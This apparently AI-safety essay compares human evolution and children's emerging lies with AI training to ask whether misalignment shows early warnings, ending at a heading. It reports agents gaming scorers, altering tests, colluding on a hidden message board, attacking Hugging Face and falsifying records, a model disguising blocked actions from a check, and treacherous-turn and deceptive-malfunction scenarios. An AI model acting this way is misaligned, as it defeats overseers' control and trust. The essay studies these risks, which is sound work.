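The genome can't list the brain's connections one by one, but it can describe a pattern that repeats many times and set rules for how connections change with experience. It can also specify simple drives, such as the taste for sugar. But it has no room for most of what an adult knows, such as French vocabulary or the way to the nearest supermarket.

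Genes can supply specific routines as well as vague urges. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels in isolation on liquid food, and when they first got a nut, they still went through the motions of burying it, even on a hard floor. A fixed routine with a simple trigger takes up little space, so a genome can contain quite a few.

AI training has a similar imbalance. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3-235B takes up 470 gigabytes, while the code for training such a model would fit in a few megabytes. Nearly everything else comes from the training data.

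Small changes to the code can still matter a great deal. The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, by common estimates. At two bits each, these differences amount to less than 9 megabytes, not counting longer insertions and deletions. On Byrnes's mapping, the two genomes are versions of a program, and each human or chimpanzee is a new run of its species' version.

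### Whether ancient and modern humans are separate runs

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope uses this mapping to argue that no modern human was ever trained in the ancestral environment. Each brain starts afresh and learns throughout life, from rewards and from errors in predicting what it will sense. Ancient and modern humans are therefore products of different training runs on different data. Pope is challenging a common reading of human history, in which evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then deployed them in the modern one, where their behavior stopped serving fitness.

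Suppose developers move the maze agent that learned to go to red doors into a maze with a blue door. If it heads for something red, it has carried the wrong goal into a new setting. But if they train a second agent from random weights in mazes with blue doors, and it learns to head for blue things, that doesn't mean the first agent's goal failed to carry over. Pope thinks the difference between ancient and modern humans is like the difference between these two agents, and so gives no reason to expect a trained AI to go wrong in a new setting.

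One reply is that the two human runs share more than a method of learning. Newborns prefer sweet liquids to plain water before they have learned anything about food. A forager's child and a city child both inherit this preference through their genomes, and in the city it leads people to eat cheap chocolate.

So the genome was shaped in one setting and went wrong in another. Selection tuned its built-in rewards for a world without chocolate or contraception, so Soares's story still works if "the system" means the genome. Pope is right if "the system" means a brain, because each brain learns in the world it lives in.

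The AI counterpart of that genome would be a training recipe. A developer might tune a reward on one set of tasks and then reuse it to train a new model on different tasks. Even if no weights carry over, the new model can learn something unwanted because the reward no longer fits, so the human case is a warning about reusing rewards. People usually cite it as evidence of how a finished model with fixed weights behaves in a new situation, but it is weaker evidence for that.

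Zvi Mowshowitz accepts for the sake of argument that humans are fresh versions of a system trained on new data, but he doesn't find this reassuring. If Pope is right, the goals a system ends up with depend heavily on its data, its training conditions and its abilities at the time. Developers plan to change all of these as they build more capable models, so experience with one run would be a poor guide to the next, and methods that work on current models might not keep working.

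Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether the human case is evidence about AI at all. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because its managers use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from this, because they already know why the cars explode and don't intend to copy the design. Mowshowitz answers that if humans had turned out to consciously maximise their genetic fitness, people would surely have become more optimistic about AI, so the opposite result should make them somewhat less optimistic.

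Mowshowitz seems right that it would have been informative to find that selection for fitness had produced creatures that want fitness. But how informative the actual result is depends on whether AI training shares the mechanism behind it. Pope has a good case that it does not, because a language model can learn about its target from its data, which early humans could not do.

### What early learning should show

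If a human lifetime is the training run, earlier hominids can't tell us much about the signs that precede misalignment within a run, because an adult *Homo erectus* was the finished product of its own run. To see what precedes an adult human's motives, one has to watch a child grow up. The AI equivalent is to follow checkpoints through a run. The reward-seeking that grew during OpenAI's o3 run then looks like a trait the system developed in training rather than one it inherited from a primitive ancestor.

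The training target also changes. No brain learns directly from fitness, because the evidence about how many descendants someone will have comes far too late. Brains learn instead from more immediate signals: innate rewards such as sweetness and relief from pain, and praise and punishment from other people.

Adults don't simply maximise those rewards either. Pope gives the example of a button that would produce the greatest possible reward in the brain but kill a loved one. Most people would refuse to press it. They learned to love that person partly because being together was rewarding, but now they care about the person and not just the reward. So within a single life too, people come to value things other than the reward that trained them, although most would be glad of this difference.

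Parents resemble AI developers in that they try to train children to follow rules and tell the truth. When a child breaks a rule and lies about it, the parents can recognise this as contrary to what they want, so lying is a reasonable test of the comparison between childhood and a training run. If children misbehave before they can hide it, there will be a period when an observer can plainly see the misbehaviour.

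### Peeking and lying at two and three

Evans and Lee (2013), in *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children*, tested 41 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds with a guessing game. An experimenter put a toy behind the child and played a matching sound, such as quacking for a duck. After the child had guessed two toys, the experimenter put down another, played an unrelated tune so the child couldn't guess it by ear, and told the child not to turn round. She then spent a minute rummaging in a bin with her back to the child while hidden cameras recorded what happened.

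Of the 65 children, 52 peeked. Forty-five of them turned back to face the front before the experimenter turned round, which suggests that they knew the rule. She covered the toy and asked whether they had peeked, and 40 per cent of the peekers (about 21 children) said no. She then asked what they thought the toy was, and 76 per cent of the liars (about 16) named it, revealing that they had peeked.

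According to the extracts in Secular Frontier's *Why be Skeptical?* (2014), between 25 and 33 per cent of the children who peeked in the younger groups lied, compared with nine of the ten who peeked in the oldest group, aged 43 to 48 months.

With only ten children, nine out of ten is compatible, by the usual statistical calculation, with a true rate anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100. Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues (2022), in *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds*, summarise similar experiments and put the rate at 20 to 30 per cent for two-year-old peekers, 50 to 60 per cent at four, and over 80 per cent after five. The rise is probably real but more gradual than the dramatic change within about a year that the figures from Evans and Lee suggest.

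Covering up a lie takes longer to learn than telling one. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, about 80 per cent of liars aged three and four give themselves away, compared with 50 per cent at six and seven. Lies also have to fit the physical evidence. Evans, Xu and Lee (2011) studied this in *When All Signs Point to You*, with 247 Chinese children aged three to five who were left alone in a room with a cup they had promised, or at least been told, not to disturb.

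Lifting the cup left evidence, so a convincing lie had to explain it. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues report that four-year-olds who kept their stories consistent tended to have better inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse.

So in these experiments, children do misbehave before they can hide it well. Most two-year-olds break the rule and then admit it. By about four, many deny it, but most of the liars still give themselves away when asked a simple follow-up question. For a couple of years, then, an adult could find out whether children break rules just by asking them.

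### Why the youngest children confess

Evans and Lee think two-year-olds may confess because they are less able to lie than older children, not because they are more moral. They also gave the children tests of executive function, the skills people use to control their attention and actions. In one, a child had to point to a small picture of a fruit while ignoring a bigger one. Children who did well at this were more likely to lie, even after Evans and Lee accounted for age.

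*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* supports part of this with better evidence, because it tested the same 97 children three times. Inhibitory control predicted how much their lying increased, but understanding that other people can hold false beliefs did not. This is surprising, since a lie is meant to create a false belief.

If this is right, a weak system can be honest because it lacks the skill to deceive. A model that admits to cheating may value honesty, or it may not yet be able to deny cheating when that would help it. Its developers would need to know which is true before relying on its successors to be equally frank.

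The youngest children's confessions may also not be genuine. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues tested 252 Polish children aged two and a half, using a toy hidden in a box. 35 per cent peeked, and 27 per cent of those denied it, but 40 per cent of the children who hadn't peeked said that they had. That is roughly 64 true confessions and 66 false ones, so a "yes" was about as likely to come from a child who hadn't peeked as from one who had.

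Some of the honesty Evans and Lee found in two-year-olds may be a habit of saying yes to adults. They couldn't check for this because only 13 of the children in their study resisted peeking. The same check would be worth making in AI, because a model that admits to cheating whenever someone asks would look candid unless researchers also asked models that hadn't cheated.

Self-control seems to help children lie, but it also helps them obey. In the Polish study, children with poor inhibitory control at two were six times as likely to peek at two and a half, and the children with the best control were those who didn't peek and truthfully said so. As children gain self-control, an observer might see less misbehaviour both because they misbehave less and because they hide it better.

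### What a lie shows about goals

None of these rates measures children's motives, and Jarrett (2013) notes in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three* that the experiment doesn't reveal them. A child who says "no" may want to avoid trouble, please the experimenter or keep playing. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues suspect that the earliest lies are spontaneous rather than deliberate. Psychologists have long used the term "pseudo-lies" for false statements that are mistakes or wishes.

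Changing the situation can reveal more about why children lie, just as silencing a leak can reveal what a beaver responds to. PsyPost describes another peeking experiment in which more than 80 per cent of the children lied when nobody appealed to them to tell the truth, whether or not the researchers threatened punishment. When a researcher said that the truth would make her happy, the rate fell to around 50 per cent. This suggests that many of the children cared about pleasing the adult, and that fear of punishment wasn't the main reason for lying.

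Estimates of the age at which deception begins also depend on who observes the child. Hoicka, Prouten and colleagues (2026), in *The Early Deception Survey (EDS)*, asked parents about 16 kinds of deception. They estimate from the answers that a quarter of children deceive in at least one way by 10 months, half by 16 months and 97.5 per cent by 38 months. But the survey results were unrelated to children's performance on laboratory deception tasks, and parents and nursery staff agreed poorly, although that comparison included only ten pairs. Parents may notice deception that laboratory tasks don't detect, or they may mistake a baby's innocent behaviour for deception.

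Nearly every child deceives, so early deception can't identify the few who will become dishonest adults. In the University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception*, Hoicka tells parents that deception is entirely normal in toddlers. Most of those toddlers grow into adults others can generally trust, so predicting a dishonest adult from an early lie would nearly always be wrong. Evans and Lee's experiments with two- and three-year-olds can't test such predictions, because they compared children of different ages and didn't follow them as they grew up.

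Language models may not go through a comparable stage. A two-year-old wants to see the toy long before it can lie well about having looked. A language model gets its concepts before its motives, and one that can already write a convincing lie for a character in a story might be able to conceal a motive as soon as it acquires one. The period when its lies are clumsy and easy to detect could then be short or missing.

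### Why a child is not a replay of an ancestor

If children are the weaker version of adults, they might seem to be usable substitutes for hominids, whose behaviour left few traces. In 1866 the German zoologist Ernst Haeckel made a similar proposal, claiming that a developing animal passes through the adult forms of its ancestors in order. He summed this up as "ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny". His best-known evidence was that human embryos have neck folds like those that become gill supports in fish.

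The American psychologist G. Stanley Hall extended the idea to the mind and saw children's games as leftovers from ancestral life. Others used it to claim that adults of supposedly inferior races had the minds of European children.

Biologists gave up Haeckel's theory in the early twentieth century. Decades before he proposed it, the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer had pointed out that embryos resemble the embryos of other species rather than their adults. A human embryo never has working gills, and its neck folds form parts of the jaw, ear and throat.

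Haeckel's theory also required evolution to add new features at the end of development, after a shortened version of everything that came before. But mutations can change any stage, and can even remove the last one. The axolotl, a Mexican salamander, keeps its larval gills for life, although its ancestors lost theirs when they matured. An adult axolotl therefore looks like its ancestors' young, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

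Comparing children with human ancestors by brain size can easily mislead. By common estimates, a newborn baby's brain is about as big as an adult chimpanzee's, and a two-year-old's is within the range of *Homo erectus*. But an adult *Homo erectus* could make stone tools, find food and raise children, and a two-year-old can do none of these things. The two-year-old is also learning to speak in sentences, which *Homo erectus* may never have done. A child has a modern human genome from the start, so it is an immature modern human at every age.

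For the same reason, a half-trained GPT-6 Astra isn't GPT-5.6 Sol, even if the two get the same score on some test. If the half-trained model lies about its work, that doesn't show that Sol lied about its own.

Haeckel's rule can hold in AI when developers train a finished model further, because they add a new stage at the end of its development. Tests of the old release then count as tests of an earlier stage of the new model. If the developers change the pretraining data and start again from random weights, the old model is not an earlier stage of the new one, so they have to save and test checkpoints from the new run.

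## Ancestors as the same learner with less culture

People 100,000 years ago already had brains as large as ours, so we learn little about them by comparing models of different sizes. If we treated them as training checkpoints, they would be almost identical to the final model. They lacked knowledge that people have worked out since, such as farming, writing, science and reliable contraception, and the options that come with it.

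"The same brain" is an approximation. Skulls suggest that the brain's shape kept changing for tens of thousands of years, and human genes have changed a little since then. But the comparison works just as well with people from 300 years ago, whose genes were hardly different from ours.

### Contraception as a new option

For nearly all of human history, people who wanted sex usually ended up with children. Withdrawal and their other ways of avoiding conception often failed. Rubber condoms became common in the nineteenth century, and the pill went on sale in 1960. By common estimates, women worldwide had about five children each in the early 1960s, more than twice today's figure. Natural selection can't change a species' motives much in two or three generations, so people's drives must be nearly the same now as they were then.

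Contraception was only one cause of the fall in births. Births in France began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before either invention, and lower child mortality and longer schooling also gave people reasons to have smaller families. But those changes also came from culture and acted on the same kind of brain.

A woman who was thirty when the contraceptive pill came out is the closest human counterpart to an AI model whose weights stay fixed while its surroundings change. She had grown up without the pill, and if she then had fewer children than she otherwise would have, the new option made the difference. Pope would object that a forager and a modern city-dweller are separate training runs, which is fair for people who lived 100,000 years apart but doesn't apply to her.

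Someone watching foragers could have inferred in advance that people want more from sex than conception, because they have sex during pregnancy and after menopause, when it can't lead to a child. Sex at those times may still serve fitness by keeping parents together, but conception still isn't the whole motive. The observer could not have predicted from this how many children people would have once they could choose. People also want children, and the number depends on how much they want them compared with everything else they could do with their time.

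### Pope's calculation

Pope attributes the growth in human ability to culture, which lets people pass some of their learning on to the next generation. In other species, he argues, an animal's learning dies with it, and only slow genetic change carries over.

He estimates how much difference this makes. Suppose a brain makes two updates per second, and a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.2 billion updates

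If the next generation receives only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it still gets the equivalent of about 120,000 updates. Natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster.

The one part in 10,000 is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If Pope's other figures are right, culture would keep up with genetic change even if people passed on only one part in 1.2 billion. The choice of unit is more doubtful. The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, which acts on many genes at once across a whole population. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more, but nobody has measured the ratio.

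Speed also can't be the full explanation. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts with stones by watching their elders. If chimpanzees passed on one part in a million of what they learned, the same arithmetic would make their culture about 1,000 times faster than their evolution. Yet they have built up nothing like human technology.

Pope concludes that AI is unlikely to repeat the human jump. Under evolution, each brain went through billions of learning steps, but nearly all the results were lost, so any species that could keep them stood to gain a huge amount. AI developers already put most of their computing power into one long training run and keep the result. Pope doesn't think they have anything like a billionfold gain still available.

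### Kulveit's reply

In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls Pope's account of evolution something between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways besides genes to pass on what they have acquired, including teaching, imitation, hormones, inherited microbes and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In parts of two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. If evolution already had a channel like that, and widening it was so valuable, it's strange that this hadn't already happened before humans.

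Kulveit suggests that something else, possibly culture itself, may have changed first and made it worthwhile to learn more from others. Once ideas spread between brains faster than they died out, a second process of evolution began, which produced the use of fire, symbolic language and trade. On this account, people's unusual capacity to learn from each other could be a result of culture rather than its cause. He compares this with chihuahuas, whose loyalty and harmlessness came from living with people, not from a hidden surplus of both in their wild ancestors.

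He also gives a toy example of a fantasy world where an ancestor who repeats exactly the right string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises its fitness by half. Its species could easily pass on a string that short, but nobody benefits until someone stumbles on it, and then progress is sudden. If human culture began with a discovery of this kind, Pope can't rule out a similar jump in AI by pointing to how developers use their computing power.

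One reader replied that Kulveit's other channels are far weaker than speech, because imitation shows how to do something but not why it works. Another said that culture takes off only when a generation passes on enough new knowledge to replace what is lost through death. This threshold can be sharp. In a hypothetical case where each generation loses 10 per cent of what it inherits and adds 5 per cent, less than 1 per cent is left after 100 generations. If each generation loses only 4 per cent, the total nearly triples. A slightly better memory or a slightly clearer language could move a species from the first case to the second, and its knowledge would then keep growing without further change to its brain.

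The threshold would explain why chimpanzees have traditions but no technology, and it saves much of Pope's mechanism, but it doesn't justify his confidence about AI. He argues that we can ignore evolution when forecasting AI if we understand why humans took off and the same cause is absent from AI. Kulveit denies that we understand why humans took off, and he seems right. Even the timing is unclear. Another commenter on Kulveit's post thinks that *Homo sapiens* was at first only moderately more capable than its relatives, and that the major change came with farming, which began about 12,000 years ago and arose independently in six places. That looks more like many groups reaching a similar point than like a lucky accident, although it is little evidence of how culture began.

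### Byrnes on autonomous learning

Byrnes returned to this part of human history in 2025, noting that people made stone tools 100,000 years ago and their descendants make nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains. Nobody outside humanity gave them bigger brains or better lessons. Language models, by contrast, had improved because people gave them more weights, new data and new training methods. Byrnes concludes that open-ended autonomous learning is a separate axis of progress from scaling. He also distinguishes it from AI systems doing AI research, because our ancestors became more capable without redesigning their own brains.

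This kind of learning means coming up with ideas, discarding the ones that don't make sense, and building on the rest indefinitely. An individual learns this way by dropping a mistaken belief for good, and a scientific community by leaving a discredited theory out of new textbooks. Byrnes said that publicly available models did not do all of this to any significant degree, because nothing they worked out in a conversation changed their weights.

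He uses "sharp left turn" for the transition to systems that can learn this way. He said it had not started, and he guessed it would be more gradual than a single training run.

He worries that a system learning by itself would keep changing its own ideas and options. A motive such as obedience, which worked well in training, would then have to keep working in conditions that training never included. One reader answered that human motives have kept working well in new conditions. People still try hard to avoid injury, although the threats now include car accidents, and the reader expects "don't kill humans" to be just as firmly fixed in AI systems. This is good evidence that drives last, but the arguments Byrnes and Soares make don't depend on drives fading, since the desire for sex also lasted but stopped producing as many children.

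### What an unchanged model should show

In AI, the counterpart of a forager is a model whose weights stay the same while it gets more time, tools, information, permissions or contact with other agents. If this comparison holds, the model's drives are already present and researchers can test for them, but the harmful behaviour appears only when its surroundings expand in these ways.

The comparison between foragers and confined language models holds better for their options than for their knowledge. A forager had never heard of hormonal contraception, but a language model's training text covers nearly everything people have written about, including how to break into computers. A confined model mostly lacks local information, such as which systems it can reach, and the time and freedom to act on what it has learned.

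A good test would compare the same weights in narrow and wide settings. Developers rarely publish such tests, but in two cases from 2026, much of what changed was the setting.

### Longer sessions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time.

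In one incident, the model was told to share its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on told participants to publish theirs. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, and took about an hour to find a way past restrictions on outside access. In another incident, an automatic check blocked something the model was attempting, so it disguised the attempt until the check no longer detected it. The model was open about this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

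A half-hour limit would have prevented the first breach. A tester who looked only at outcomes would then have recorded nothing wrong, but one who read the transcript might have noticed the model looking for a way out. That search would be a precursor because it had the same motive as the breach, which the model needed more than half an hour to carry out.

But the weights had changed as well. OpenAI trained this model for long-running tasks, and says its earlier models stopped when they met such restrictions. Those models may have had as strong a tendency to pursue the goal but less persistence, or they may have been more likely to accept a restriction. OpenAI has not published a comparison of short and long sessions with the same model, which would help separate the effect of time from the effect of training.

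Some of the misbehaviour may not have come from a drive. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. A model that has forgotten a restriction can break it without a hidden motive. A short test would miss this too, but for a different reason, because the model would not have forgotten anything yet. But forgetting can't explain the disguise, because the model knew what it was evading.

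### Agents that learned from one another

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a closer parallel to culture. Two researchers from METR, which tests the abilities of AI agents, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking problems and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

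The people who made the problems estimated that 30 to 40 per cent were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents with impossible problems began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared system. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board over five days, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

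What one agent learned became available to the others. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same problem and a much larger budget, and the newcomer later directed the work of hundreds of others. Agents developed conventions for naming themselves and replying, and later a way of signing messages, because some had been impersonating others. Some risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone.

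These were evaluation runs, not training, so the agents' weights stayed the same while their behaviour changed. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack until one confirmed a way in, and the share then rose quickly to over nine-tenths. Most had already been trying to fool the program that would score their work, and they hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

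That inclination could itself be a proxy drive. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Helping another agent would have served the training target in those cases, but this time it worked against the developer. The agents may also have read messages from other agents as instructions, in which case obedience would partly explain what they did.

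The details are less certain than the main events. The investigators had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that it made errors they didn't notice for some time, and that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

### Earlier signs in confined use

Earlier, more confined agents had shown some of the same tendencies. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that the typical publicly known case six months earlier was a single agent that altered tests so its work would pass, or opened answer files it was not supposed to see. Agents were therefore already known to cheat for good scores, but she was surprised by the scale of their cooperation, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other, and their efforts to falsify the records of their actions. She and her colleagues had not previously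 seen agents cover up misconduct in sophisticated ways.

Agents had also communicated without authorisation before. OpenAI says agents used message boards during training from May, although the investigators did not check this. They did examine the record of an agent that found a message board in late June. On 6 July, after a security investigation, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the shared system, which by its account erased all the messages. New runs began the next evening, and within about 20 hours some agents were leaving each other messages again.

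Nobody could run this experiment on people. OpenAI removed what the agents had written but, as far as outsiders can tell, kept much the same kind of learner, and the habit returned in less than a day. If that is typical, deleting a group's shared knowledge slows the group down but does little to change the motives that produced the knowledge.

The May message boards also complicate the comparison. If messages from other agents led to higher scores in training, then training may have strengthened the habit of looking for them. Some of the change would then be in the weights, and the July agents would not simply be older models with more freedom. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to be able to examine questions such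 as how this behaviour arises and whether it emerges suddenly.

### Whether open-ended learning has begun

Byrnes's claim that the transition hadn't started is harder to defend after these events. The agents proposed ideas, reproduced each other's results and built on them for days. OpenAI's account includes a more benign example. The result that OpenAI's model published against instructions was an improvement in training small language models, and several later record-breaking entries in the same public contest used it. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which credited the discovery.

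Both examples fall short of what Byrnes describes. The contest ranks entries by the number of training steps they need, so the ranking separated good ideas from bad ones. Byrnes has in mind a learner that can tell them apart by itself in fields with no such ranking.

The Hugging Face agents judged ideas for themselves, but they got something important wrong. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed the scoring program would also read the record of how they got each answer, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's scoring did not include that check, and the agents could have received full marks by handing in the answers. Human cultures have kept false beliefs for much longer than five days, so the mistake doesn't show that the agents were incapable of accumulating knowledge. It does suggest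 that they were better at adding to their shared beliefs than at correcting them.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity on the board fell sharply. Nothing they had learned was in their weights. Kulveit had pointed to the same limitation in GPT-4, which could follow a new explanation in one chat but retained none of it in the next. Agents can keep what they learn in a shared store of notes, but only while the store lasts. A developer could make the knowledge permanent by training a new model on the notes. Human evolution has no counterpart to that step, because nothing people write down gets into their children's genes.

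## How the mapping changes the chance of an early warning

Each mapping gives developers a different set of ancestors to test. One training run can provide hundreds of checkpoints, whereas a company may release only a few models a year. If a system misbehaves openly for only a short part of its development, developers might catch it by testing checkpoints but miss it if they test only released models.

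### A simple model of the warning interval

The model below is an illustration made for this comparison, and its numbers are assumptions. Suppose an AI system, as it becomes more capable, first forms a proxy drive, then becomes able to act on that drive in ways people can see, and then becomes able to conceal the drive. A precursor in behaviour can serve as a warning only between the second event and the third.

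On a logarithmic scale of capability, equal distances represent equal ratios. Let *w* be the width of the interval in which a warning is possible, and *s* the distance between one tested system and the next. If nobody knows where the interval lies, the chance that it contains at least one tested system is the smaller of 1 and *w*/*s*. An interval at least as wide as the gap between tested systems always contains one, and an interval half as wide as the gap has a 50% chance of containing one.

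If *w* is 0.3, which is a doubling on a base-10 scale, a system that begins to misbehave openly at a capability of 10 can conceal it at 20. If each release is five times as capable as the last, *s* is 0.70 and the chance of a warning is 43 per cent. Releases at 3, 15 and 75 would put one between 10 and 20, but releases at 1, 5 and 25 would not. In a family of models where each size is twice as capable as the one below, *s* is 0.30 and the chance is nearly 100 per cent, and with closely spaced checkpoints it is 100 per cent.

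The width, meaning how much a system's capability grows before it learns to conceal its drive, is a guess. The three columns assume that capability grows by about a quarter, doubles or quadruples. The choice of width matters most for releases.

| Step between tested systems | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold (s = 0.70) | 14% | 43% | 86% |
| Twofold (s = 0.30) | 33% | nearly 100% | 100% |
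| 2 per cent (s = 0.01) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Outsiders have a lower chance of an early warning than developers because they can't test the models a company withholds. If a company withheld every second model, as OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the gaps between the models outsiders can test would double, and their chance of testing one in the interval would fall from 43 per cent to 21 per cent. Competitors' models can fill some of the gaps. If three companies release models at unrelated points, and each has a 43 per cent chance of releasing one in the interval, the chance that at least one of them does is 81 per cent, provided the same drive forms in all three companies' models at about the same capability.

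A system may also have several drives, each with its own interval. With four unrelated drives and fivefold steps, the chance of a warning is 89 per cent for at least one drive but only 3 per cent for all four. The Hugging Face attack, for example, surprised researchers who already knew that agents cheated for good scores.

A warning also has to leave time for a response. If capability doubles every six months, a twofold gap in capability gives people six months to notice the fault, understand it and fix it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith discusses "warning shots", failures in weaker systems that reveal a larger danger. He prefers early ones because they are easier to control and give researchers longer to work on the problem. He adds that even a well-publicised warning may not lead to a solution if the problem is hard.

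### If concealment comes first

If a system can conceal a drive before it can act on it, there is no interval in which testers could see the drive openly, and testing more checkpoints will not create one. Language models may be close to this case, because they learn to write convincing lies before they acquire anything like motives.

However, concealment takes several abilities, which may not develop at the same time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that current systems already show the building blocks of a treacherous turn, including deception and an understanding of their own circumstances, and that these are more dangerous in combination. A model that lies well but doesn't know which of its actions people record can hide its conduct in conversation and still leave evidence in the logs. OpenAI's long-running model hid a blocked action from an automatic check but described it openly in its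 reasoning, so anyone who read the transcript could still detect that kind of misconduct after the check no longer could.

### Whether the scales are interchangeable

The model assumes that doubling size doubles capability, and it uses the same interval for sizes, checkpoints and releases. Evidence on evaluation awareness, an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested, gives reason to doubt this. A system needs this ability, among other things, to behave well only when it is observed.

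*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this ability grows predictably with model size, based on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) finds no such pattern within two model families. It uses probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting signs of this awareness in a model's internal activity, and scores them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

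In the Qwen 2.5 family, the best score was 0.711 for the model with 0.5 billion weights, 0.792 at 3 billion and 0.690 at 7 billion. The two largest models scored 0.754 at 14 billion and 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, the score fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion weights to 0.586 at 27 billion.

The 2025 paper left out Qwen models because their awareness patterns were anomalous, which explains part of the disagreement. Leaving them out doesn't explain the decline in Gemma 2, although the earlier paper studied the newer Gemma 3. A probe also shows only that a model contains the information, which the model may not use. But if this awareness can fall as models grow, a large model may be worse at concealment than a small one, and models of increasing size may enter and leave the interval more than once. The figure of nearly 100 per cent for smaller models is therefore much less secure than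 the arithmetic suggests.

### Whether the test separates the drive from the target

A system inside the interval gives no warning unless someone tests it in a situation where its drive and its target lead to different actions. For example, a developer could test a thousand checkpoints of the maze agent in mazes with red doors and learn nothing about its attraction to red.

If testers have a 50 per cent chance of including a revealing situation, the chance of an early warning falls from 43 to 21 per cent for releases and from 100 to 50 per cent for checkpoints. To bring it back up, testers would need a different test, because running the same uninformative test on twice as many checkpoints would not help.

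This matters most when the ancestor is the same learner with less culture. There is only one set of weights, so the developer can't improve the odds by spacing models more closely. The chance of a warning depends instead on how many kinds of situation the tests cover. Suppose a model could meet 200 kinds of situation after release, and the developer picks 50 of them at random to test. If the drive causes trouble in one of the 200, the developer has a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If it causes trouble in five, the chance is about 77 per cent.

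Even this is generous, because it assumes someone can list the 200 situations beforehand. In 1900, nobody studying family size could have tested people's reaction to the contraceptive pill. The agents that attacked Hugging Face created part of their new situation themselves by turning a shared system into a message board.

Running many copies doesn't make an early warning much more likely either. Copies with the same weights have the same drives, so a million of them behaving well in familiar conditions provide far less than a million independent pieces of evidence. They could also go wrong together. Hubinger and colleagues warn that as people rely more on automated systems, they will eventually be unable to recover if many AI systems fail at the same time for the same reason.

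### Bostrom's case that the warning never comes

Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel disagree about the order of the last two events. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the 2014 book, illustrates the treacherous turn with a story about how people could misread a good safety record.

In the story, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, and as the machines get smarter, the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a much more general system in a sealed environment, where it behaves better as it gets smarter. They release it, and it causes a catastrophe. The safety record was accurate, but past a certain point more intelligence made the system more dangerous.

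The trucks share no weights with the final system, and probably no motives, so their record is weak evidence about it. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is better evidence because one company built both models and gave them the same tests, though concealment could explain part of the improvement.

The Alignment Forum's entry on the *Treacherous Turn* describes the change in terms of thresholds. A system does best by cooperating and trading with others until it passes a certain level, after which it can take what it wants by force. Another threshold is the point at which it can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

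In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith calls the version that involves deliberate pretence "strategic betrayal". In his earlier paper, he argued that warning shots should become rarer as systems get better at strategy, even if developers make no progress on alignment.

Bostrom also considers a system that doesn't mind being shut down because it expects the programmers to give its successor similar goals. It might malfunction on purpose, in an interesting or reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure draw the wrong lesson and trust the next system more. The precursor in the old release would then mislead developers about the new one. The interval model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that anyone who sees misconduct will interpret it correctly. Such a plan would take great strategic skill, so it is a poor explanation for clumsy faults in today's models.

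### Goertzel's case that deception is hard

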